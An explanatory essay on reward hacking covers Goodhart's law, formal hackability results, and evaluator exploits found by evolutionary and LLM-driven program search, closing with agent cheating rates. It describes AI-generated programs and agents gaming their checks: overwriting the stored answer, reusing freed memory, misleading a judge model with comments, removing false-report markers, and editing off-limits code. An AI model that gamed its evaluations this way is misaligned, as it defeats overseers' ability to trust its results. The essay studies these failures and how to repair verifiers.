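Theory and controlled experiments can show what makes a search likely to exploit its score, although anecdotes can't establish how often this happens. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with the CoastRunners boat and the evolved radio, then asks when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. Theoretical and experimental results so far support the general worry about proxies, but some popular versions of it are too strong.

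### Goodhart's law and its variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the first version of Goodhart's law in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. Discussing the new idea of money supply targets, he suggested that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) made the broader claim that every measure becomes a bad measure once it becomes a target, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

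The broader claim is too strong, because ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced the oscillator he wanted even though his score was a target in all of them.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms that often occur together. In their basic model, G is the goal, M is the measure, and someone keeps only the candidates whose M is above a threshold.

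In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the error follow bell curves with the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is only about 2 points better than average on the goal. Selection still helps, because higher scorers are still better on average. The nearest case is Ofria's mutants, which performed a telltale task only some of the time, so the ones that passed his test were partly lucky. The match is loose because the randomness had itself evolved.

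In the extremal variant, the measure follows the goal within the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Feldt's aircraft brake closely matches this example, because the simulator recorded the force correctly until the number grew too large for the computer's memory. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the measure stops following the goal abruptly.

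In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching anyone. The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers had much the same effect, although the candidate program itself intervened, while Manheim and Garrabrant have in mind an intervention by the person who uses the measure.

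The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The CoastRunners boat similarly scored points from targets that kept reappearing. But the cobra breeders wanted money before the authorities offered a reward, whereas the agent controlling the boat had no earlier goal that could conflict with OpenAI's.

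A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one doesn't resemble what Goodhart was talking about. The exploits in evolutionary search partly support both complaints. Most combine extremal and causal features, and random error alone explains almost none.

### When more searching makes the result worse

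The regressional variant only makes a score too optimistic. A harder search can produce a worse result only if the errors are of a different kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, especially on its tail, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. With a long tail, very large discrepancies are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

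Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score measures quality exactly, except that a flaw adds between 0 and 1,000 points to the score of one candidate in 100,000.

A search that tries 100 candidates has a 99.9% chance of finding no flawed ones. Its winner will then be about 2.5 points better than average, and its score will be accurate. A search that tries ten million candidates will find about 100 flawed ones. The one with the largest flaw will win, and that flaw will probably add about 990 points to its score. Its true quality will be close to average, which is worse than that of the smaller search's winner.

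El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. The weak law applies here once flawed candidates dominate. Feldt's brake is an example of the strong law, because the controllers got perfect scores by applying enough force to destroy the aircraft.

According to the summary of earlier work in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), however, whether a proxy fails depends on how thick the discrepancy's tail is relative to the goal's. If excellent candidates are common enough compared with large errors, a high score can remain good evidence of quality. The paper's own theory also doesn't require the discrepancy to be independent of the goal, which makes it more relevant to evolved exploits, whose errors are seldom independent of what the candidate does. In Feldt's simulator,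 for example, the largest errors occurred at the largest forces, which were also the most dangerous.

These theorems are hard to apply in advance. A designer would need to know how often very large errors occur, and those errors come from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Why the exploit often comes first

A search can also favor exploits simply because there are more of them. Suppose that a solution the designer wants turns up once in 10⁹ random candidates, that an exploit turns up once in 10⁵, and that both earn the top score. The chance that the first top scorer is an exploit is

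10⁻⁵ ÷ (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.9999

or about 9,999 cases in 10,000. The search needs about 100,000 candidates on average to find an exploit and a billion to find a solution of the intended kind.

Patching helps less than one might expect. The table keeps intended solutions at one in 10⁹ and makes exploits rarer.

| How often exploits turn up | Chance that the first top scorer is an exploit |
|---|---|
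| 1 in 10⁵ | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10⁷ | 99% |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 50% |
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 1% |

A designer who has eliminated 99% of the exploits will still see one of the remaining ones first 99% of the time. This may be partly why Krcah and Ofria needed several rounds of repairs.

The calculation assumes that the search draws candidates at random, but a real search follows the score. Partial credit can therefore change the odds in either direction. In the experiment by Lenski and his colleagues, a complex logic function evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded. In Sims's first experiments on land, every increase in a creature's height raised its score, which led the search to the falling towers.

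Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing the task. One experiment in their collection comes close to measuring how many candidates of each kind exist. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two wheels, two motors and two light sensors, and used evolution to set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a classic design from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, which turns the robot left, toward the light.

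The evolved robots reached the light, but often in ways that differed from Braitenberg's design. Some backed into it. Others spun toward it in loops, steering with small changes in curvature. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large share of the possible settings produced spinning. Braitenberg's design took up only a tiny share, because it requires the robot to keep correcting its course with slight turns in both directions.

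Although spinning looks inefficient, it still worked at high motor speeds, when a robot of the classic design couldn't adjust quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. The experiment supports the idea that a search tends to find plentiful solutions. In this case the plentiful solution was also a good one, which shows that a solution can be easy to find without being an exploit.

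### A strict definition of hacking

Skalse and colleagues define hacking by comparing pairs of policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no change from one policy π′ to another policy π would raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

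Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each set of numbers in the table gives the values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A plan with a higher proxy score is never truly worse |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
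| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | More rooms are always worth more than fewer |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

Depending on small changes in the numbers, a reward that leaves out a room can thus be harmless, and one that counts every room equally can cause trouble.

The table assumes that the robot follows one of eight fixed plans. If it can also act at random, even the proxy in the first row becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points under both rewards. Cleaning the whole house with a probability of five in six, and otherwise doing nothing, earns an average of 1.67 points under the proxy but 2.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two plans in the wrong order.

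Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The robot also illustrates one version of the proof, for policies that can depend on past events. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Here the best policy is to clean everything and the worst is to clean nothing. Choosing randomly between these two, with the right probability, can match any other policy's return under a given reward. To match the policy of cleaning the attic and bedroom, the robot must clean everything with probability 2/3 under the true reward and probability 1 under the proxy. At any probability in between, such as 5/6, the mixture is better than that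 policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy. Two rewards avoid this conflict only if the matching probabilities are equal for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically.

The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states, finitely many actions (at least two), and no unreachable states. It still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. But any finite set of at least two different policies allows some useful unhackable pairs, as the cleaning robot's eight plans do. Potential-based bonuses are safe under this definition too, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

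A hackable proxy can still work in practice. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either of them and the loss would be tiny. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1 point each, but the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and 0.1 each for the other two. The proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. But cleaning all three rooms still gets the highest proxy score, so an agent that optimizes this proxy perfectly does what its owner wants.

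Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because real agents often settle on imperfect policies and further training can change their behavior abruptly. They acknowledge that this strictness weakens their conclusion, and they leave it to later work to show when a hackable proxy is safe with high probability or under limited optimization.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more alarming result in 2020 under narrower assumptions. They studied proxies that leave out some of the things people care about, in settings where each further gain is worth less and requires giving up more of something else. Optimizing such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The cleaning robot avoids this because cleaning the attic never makes the kitchen dirtier.

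### Sudden drops in the true reward

Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether training leads to reward hacking. They built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and trained agents on them. Skalse and colleagues report that optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

The other four settings show that a deliberately imperfect proxy doesn't always cause hacking. But Pan's team built these proxies to study the problem, so the result isn't an estimate of how often designers get rewards wrong.

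Pan and colleagues also found that hacking could begin suddenly. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Ibarz and colleagues had published similar curves in 2018 from agents trained on a learned reward.

A proxy objective could fail suddenly late in a search if the exploit is rare. An exploit that turns up once in 100,000 trials has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 trials, a 63% chance in the first 100,000, and is almost certain to appear within a million. Once it appears, its high score lets it take over quickly. A short pilot run would therefore probably miss it. The proxy score wouldn't reveal the collapse either, so the designer has to measure the true goal separately throughout training.

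Better training can produce the same kind of jump. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues improved the training of Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that many researchers use as a test. The runner learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

In the cases that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, greater ability led an agent to the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack but apparently away from the phantom items in Minecraft. Ability helps an agent both find exploits and do the task properly, so the result depends on which brings more reward.

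Language models show similar effects when the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which text people would rate highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favor length. Selecting answers by their score then produces longer answers that are no better.

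A team under Paul Christiano at OpenAI trained a language model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered the text toward a wedding party whatever story it started from. In one case, it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scores highest however the story begins.

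The models in the 2022 paper weren't capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and the paper also warns that the patterns it measured might break down for models that were.

### Inventions and exploits

All these results take the true goal as given. But whether a solution is "unintended" depends on what its designer had in mind. Lehman and colleagues similarly treat surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience.

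The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows shows how much the label can vary. Cully and his colleagues wanted a robot that could adapt to damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. The elbow gait came from a collection they had evolved in simulation beforehand. They ignored the first few tenths of a second when measuring foot contact, so touching the ground before the robot flipped onto its back didn't count.

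Lehman and colleagues list this gait among the valid solutions that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues mention it alongside Sims's falling towers as an example of exploitative behavior.

Both descriptions are reasonable for some purpose. A robot with damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows, but a robot that carries a camera on its back would be useless upside down. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how far its arm could move a small box by pushing. The search found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open and let it hold the box. This defeated the purpose of the restriction, but it would have been a welcome result in a study of damaged robots.

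The objection is therefore correct that the label depends on someone's purpose, but that doesn't make the label arbitrary. Once people say what the robot is for, they can test whether a gait serves that purpose.

However, people don't always state the whole purpose. In a project with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, researchers used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a machine for nuclear fusion research that confines plasma (electrically charged gas) with magnetic coils. The center's physicists had spent years perfecting conventional controllers. They were astonished when an agent first kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which they hadn't thought possible.

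Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalled in a 2023 interview that the agent had used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists would have spared those coils, but nobody had given the agent a reason to. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new control strategy, but asked the team never to use it again in case something broke. The team removed the coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and it then succeeded without straining the machine that way.

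Lehman distinguishes reward hacking, in which a search raises the score without achieving the goal, from negative side effects, in which it achieves the goal but does damage, as when a robot reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase. By this standard the fusion controller had a side effect, because the plasma was stable. But if the goal was stable plasma in a machine that would still work the next day, the controller put the goal at risk. The category depends on how the goal is worded, but the fix is the same in either case.

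One way to separate inventions from exploits is to ask whether the designer would accept the solution after learning how it works. This test allows for pleasant surprises and fits the definition by Krakovna and colleagues, which refers to the intended outcome. People can still disagree about the answer. Lenat, for example, was happy with his winning fleets, but the tournament's directors changed the rules.

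Another way is to test the solution under conditions that played no part in the search. Feldt's controllers would have failed such a test on their first real landing, but a solution evolved by Babak Hodjat's team passed one. The task was to reproduce a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several input signals, and the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

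Such a test requires someone to decide which conditions matter. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. One evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid and elegant solution. It was for that trail, but an organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would presumably stop too soon on a longer one.

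Sometimes only an explanation can show whether a surprising result is right. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated lasers, crystals and other optical parts to produce complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He was sure that the parts he allowed could produce entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a form with 10.

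Krenn discussed it for days with his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, and worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about. The arrangement left undetermined which crystal had produced the photons, which added a possibility he hadn't counted. He and his colleagues generalized the idea, and other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

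Punch's physicists had also got a result they considered impossible, when the search put all their carbon atoms at the same point. A gap in the model allowed that result, whereas Krenn had thought his impossible because of a gap in his own reasoning. The scores were excellent in both cases, so the researchers couldn't have used them to tell which kind of gap they had found.

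## Evolutionary search with language models, 2023 to 2026

GenProg built its patches from code already in the faulty program. In the newest kind of evolutionary search, a large language model writes the changes instead. These models are trained on vast amounts of human code, so their changes often make sense as programs. Searches that use them have found new mathematics and faster software, but also exploits that random changes would almost never produce.

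### A model writes, an evaluator scores, an archive remembers

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is the best-known early example. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the cap set problem. The task is to find the largest set of n-digit lists, using only 0, 1 and 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position (counting 3 and 6 as zero). With two digits, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form such a set. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six digits.

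FunSearch evolves a short function that gives every list a priority, rather than evolving the set itself. A fixed program, which the researchers wrote, builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The function's score is the size of the finished set.

In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier functions from its archive, favoring short ones with high scores. It puts them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one as version 1. The prompt ends with the function header for version 2, and the language model writes the body. The evaluator runs the new function and stores it with its score, unless the function crashes, takes too long or returns something invalid.

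The archive holds several separate populations of functions. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of these populations and restarts each one with the best function from a surviving population. The language model never changes, so any progress has to come from the functions kept in the archive. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

Older methods for evolving programs required researchers to design a set of allowed mutations for each problem. Mutating programs by typing random characters would be hopeless, since 95 keyboard characters allow about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different lines of 20 characters. A language model writes plausible lines directly. It can also combine two parent programs given in its prompt, as crossover does.

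FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, gives the model more to change. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
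| What the model receives | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions with more context and feedback |

It isn't clear how much of the success is due to evolution. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that asking a model for many independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. If so, some of these exploits probably don't need evolution either, because a single attempt can contain one, and picking the highest-scoring attempt is enough to select it.

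### Programs that run on the machine that scores them

A program can read files, change variables and call other software, whereas a string of bits that encodes a robot's moves can only move the robot. In these searches the program often runs on the same computer as the code that scores it, so it can alter that code too.

Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that this makes evolved code especially prone to reward hacking, probably more so than restricted kinds of object. Over time his team saw programs that tampered with their own inputs or with shared variables, and programs whose output triggered special cases in the scoring code, such as lists in which every number was the same. One program found the evaluator's copy of the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. The GenProg candidate that deleted its answer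 files had also exploited its access to the correct answers.

Other programs returned the wrong type of output, such as complex numbers where the evaluator was designed for real numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is minus the square of the error, so that a perfect answer scores 0 and any other real answer scores less. Because the square of the imaginary unit i is −1, an answer that is wrong by 10i has a squared error of −100 and scores +100.

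AlphaEvolve's users had similar trouble. One of them describes in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) how the system created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Python allows this, so an evaluator that measures the length of a three-item list can get a result of a million. AlphaEvolve's developers had collected common patterns of this kind, and a second model checked each new experiment for these patterns before the search began. This caught many problems, but exploits still commonly appeared during the runs.

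A model that is allowed to rewrite more code can break more of the evaluator's assumptions. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to speed up computer systems, found that rewriting whole files led to more frequent and subtler reward hacking than making small edits. In one case, the evaluation had left a memory limit undefined, which caused an error. The evolved program caught the error and continued without a memory limit.

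### When another model is the judge

For some tasks nobody can write an exact scoring formula, so researchers use a second language model as part of the evaluator. In ACES, a system that Pourcel and colleagues built to generate programming puzzles, one model wrote a puzzle and its solution, and another labeled which of ten skills the puzzle required. ACES tried to fill an archive with a puzzle for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of skills.

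In an experiment that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to put a detailed comment at the top of its code, listing impressive skills such as processing tree-shaped data. The code below was simple and unrelated to those skills, but the labeling model repeated the comment's list. As a result, most of the archive filled up with entries that looked diverse but differed mostly in their comments.

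Pourcel's team solved this by giving the labeling model only the code, without the comments. This worked because the code contained everything the model had to judge, and the comments could only mislead it.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built Rainbow Teaming, a system that evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find and fix the model's weaknesses. The fitness function was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. Some evolved prompts were so unusual that they caused errors in both the model under test and the classifier, which marked safe answers as unsafe. As a result, the archive of evolved prompts filled up with ones that didn't work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

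### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated an operation from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into a kernel. The search then tried to make the kernel faster. In each round the models were given up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposed four new ones. A kernel counted as correct if its output matched PyTorch's.

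The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those. For a few operations, it reported speed-ups of 50 times or more. Sakana AI's announcement promised gains of 10 to 100 times, according to the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The publisher updated the report within days because outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains.

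A Twitter user, @main_horse, had tested the kernels and found that some avoided the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this, attributed it to a memory exploit in the evaluation code, and strengthened the evaluator. Its paper now describes the exploit as affecting a small percentage of cases.

KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used, shows how a memory exploit can work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench ran the reference program first and the new kernel second. When a program finishes, the computer usually marks its memory as free without erasing it. A kernel that requests a block of the same size may therefore receive the block that still holds the correct answer. If it returns that block unchanged, it passes the test very quickly without computing anything.

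Some KernelBench tasks didn't require an exploit of this kind, because their answer hardly depended on the input. One example takes the average of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n fractions that add up to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a kernel can return 1/n without reading the input. The biggest speed-up in the February paper's highlights, 112 times, was on a task with a similar weakness. That task adjusts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, and then takes the average.

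Sakana's researchers returned to the problem in September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their improved system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known flaws. The paper also shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

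A few such kernels can distort an average badly. If 197 kernels really ran 1.5 times as fast and three appeared to run 110 times as fast, the average speed-up over all 200 would be 3.13, while the median would still be 1.5. The median in the February paper was therefore more reliable than the headline speed-ups, though it could still be distorted because kernels that skipped the check also counted as successes.

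The September paper introduces stricter tests that vary the inputs and starting values and measure running time in several ways. Under these tests the system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, a much smaller speedup than the first announcement had suggested.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to fix and write software. The system starts with one simple agent. At each step, it picks an agent from its archive, preferring those with good scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

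After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The language model inside the agents stayed the same. The improvements were in the code around it, such as better editing tools.

In a separate case study, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent achieved a high score without solving the problem by removing the markers that the scoring function used to detect false reports. This kind of hacking was more frequent when the researchers didn't hide the scoring functions from the agents.

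Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from modifying the code that runs the archive and chooses parents, as Lenat had eventually done with part of Eurisko. But the scoring function relied on the agent's own output, so an agent could change its score without modifying the protected code.

### Leaky verifiers and how to repair them

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, which seem less prone to unintended solutions because the goal is usually exact. The system matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited loopholes in the set-up, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source of loopholes was the use of cheap language models that gave unreliable answers during scoring. Another was a "leaky verifier", a checking program that tests a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold at infinitely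 many.

Suppose a function has to be non-negative everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. The oscillators that Bell Labs evolved in the 1990s exploited the same kind of gap between measurements.

Limiting how fast the function may change is a better repair than testing more points, which only makes the gaps smaller. If the slope is never steeper than L and the test points are a distance h apart, every x lies within h/2 of a test point, so the function at x is at most Lh/2 lower than at that test point. A value of at least Lh/2 at every test point then guarantees that the function never goes below zero. For the cosine above, L is about 63 and h is 0.1, so each value would have to be at least 3.14. The values are only 1, so the verifier would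 reject the function.

AlphaEvolve tests a verifier unusually hard. In the mode the team mostly used, it evolves programs that search for constructions, each with perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best one so far. A program can try millions of constructions in that time, so it is likely to find a flaw in the verifier that only one construction in a million would reveal.

Two exploits occurred in the work behind *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has read, and an eviction policy decides which entries to drop when memory is short. The evaluator did not check that the list of entries an evolved policy kept was short enough, and evolution found a change that left the list uncut. The researchers added the missing check, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again.

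In a later run, the best program had changed code that was supposed to be off-limits. The researchers discarded it and reported an earlier program from step 1,073. They note that the standard prompt asked the model to suggest improvements but did not specify which parts to leave alone.

An exploit can also ruin the rest of a search. If a population contains 50 genuine kernels that score 1.5 each and one exploit that scores 110, and parents are chosen in proportion to their scores, the exploit will be chosen in 59% of draws (110 ÷ 185). Rank-based selection, which Thompson and Layzell used, limits this advantage. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second agent read every candidate that passes and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents. But a misleading comment might fool that agent, as one fooled the labeling model in ACES.

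In *Progress over Points* (2025), evolved programs had to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. They could change any part of the code, but just before each test the evaluator restored its own training data, test data and formula for measuring errors, so changes to these had no effect. Under these conditions, the best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record.

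### Cap sets and proofs

FunSearch's best-known result shows how useful a strict evaluator is. The search found a cap set of 512 elements in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, in only four of 140 runs.

Anyone can check this result completely. For any two lists in the set, exactly one other list would bring the sum to zero, so a computer only has to confirm that this list isn't in the set. With 512 lists there are 512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 pairs, and checking them all takes a fraction of a second. The check also doesn't depend on the computer that ran the search. A program that tampered with FunSearch's evaluator might have received a false high score during the run, but an invalid set would fail as soon as someone tested it on another computer.

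In a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed from the code that an evolved function treated certain groups of positions alike. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and obtained the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow.

A direct check of this kind can verify one finite object, but showing that a construction works in infinitely many cases requires a proof. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid whose side length is a prime number. The evaluator had tested it on only a limited number of primes. Another AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers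 checked it by hand.

A proof checker rules out gaps and false steps in a proof of any length by any author, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that someone has to supply the statement whose proof is checked. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because there are no such primes. A mistake in translating a theorem can make it empty in the same way, and a search that gets credit for any accepted proof would then succeed easily. People therefore still have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Dharna and colleagues add that an optimizer could learn to exploit the checker, since it is also software.

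### Cheating rates in current agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often language-model agents exploit their tests. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 25 scenarios where an agent can pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists the highest rates as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

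These figures, unlike the collections of anecdotes, also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, so the models' rates can be compared. But Gray Swan also chose those scenarios, so a rate of 4.1% across 25 situations with a loophole isn't an estimate of how often the agent cheats in ordinary work, where loopholes may be rarer or harder to notice.

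Any such count also depends on detection. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old records of agent tests for cheating and had people confirm each case. It warns that its search tool may have missed some, so its numbers cover only what the tool detected and don't measure how the models behave in general. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* avoids part of this problem. Its agents optimize code against a score that is easy to compute, and the researchers then compare that score with results on realistic tasks that the agents never had access to. If the score improves but the results on the realistic tasks don't, the difference reveals the exploit even if nobody spotted it in the code.

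Gray Swan says that even low rates matter because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The cause can also differ from the one in evolutionary search. Sims's towers and Layzell's receivers emerged during the search that rewarded them. Gray Swan traces much of the cheating to earlier training, in which a model rewarded for passing checks can learn to pass them without doing the work. A model that has learned this then does the same on new tasks, including ones that offer no reward.

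When such a model writes the mutations for an evolutionary search, the two causes combine. If each proposal had an independent 0.8% chance of containing an exploit, a search with 1,000 proposals would expect about eight, with a 99.97% chance of at least one. The evaluator would then rank an exploit above the genuine solutions if it scored higher. A low cheating rate therefore protects a single run much better than a search that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the best.
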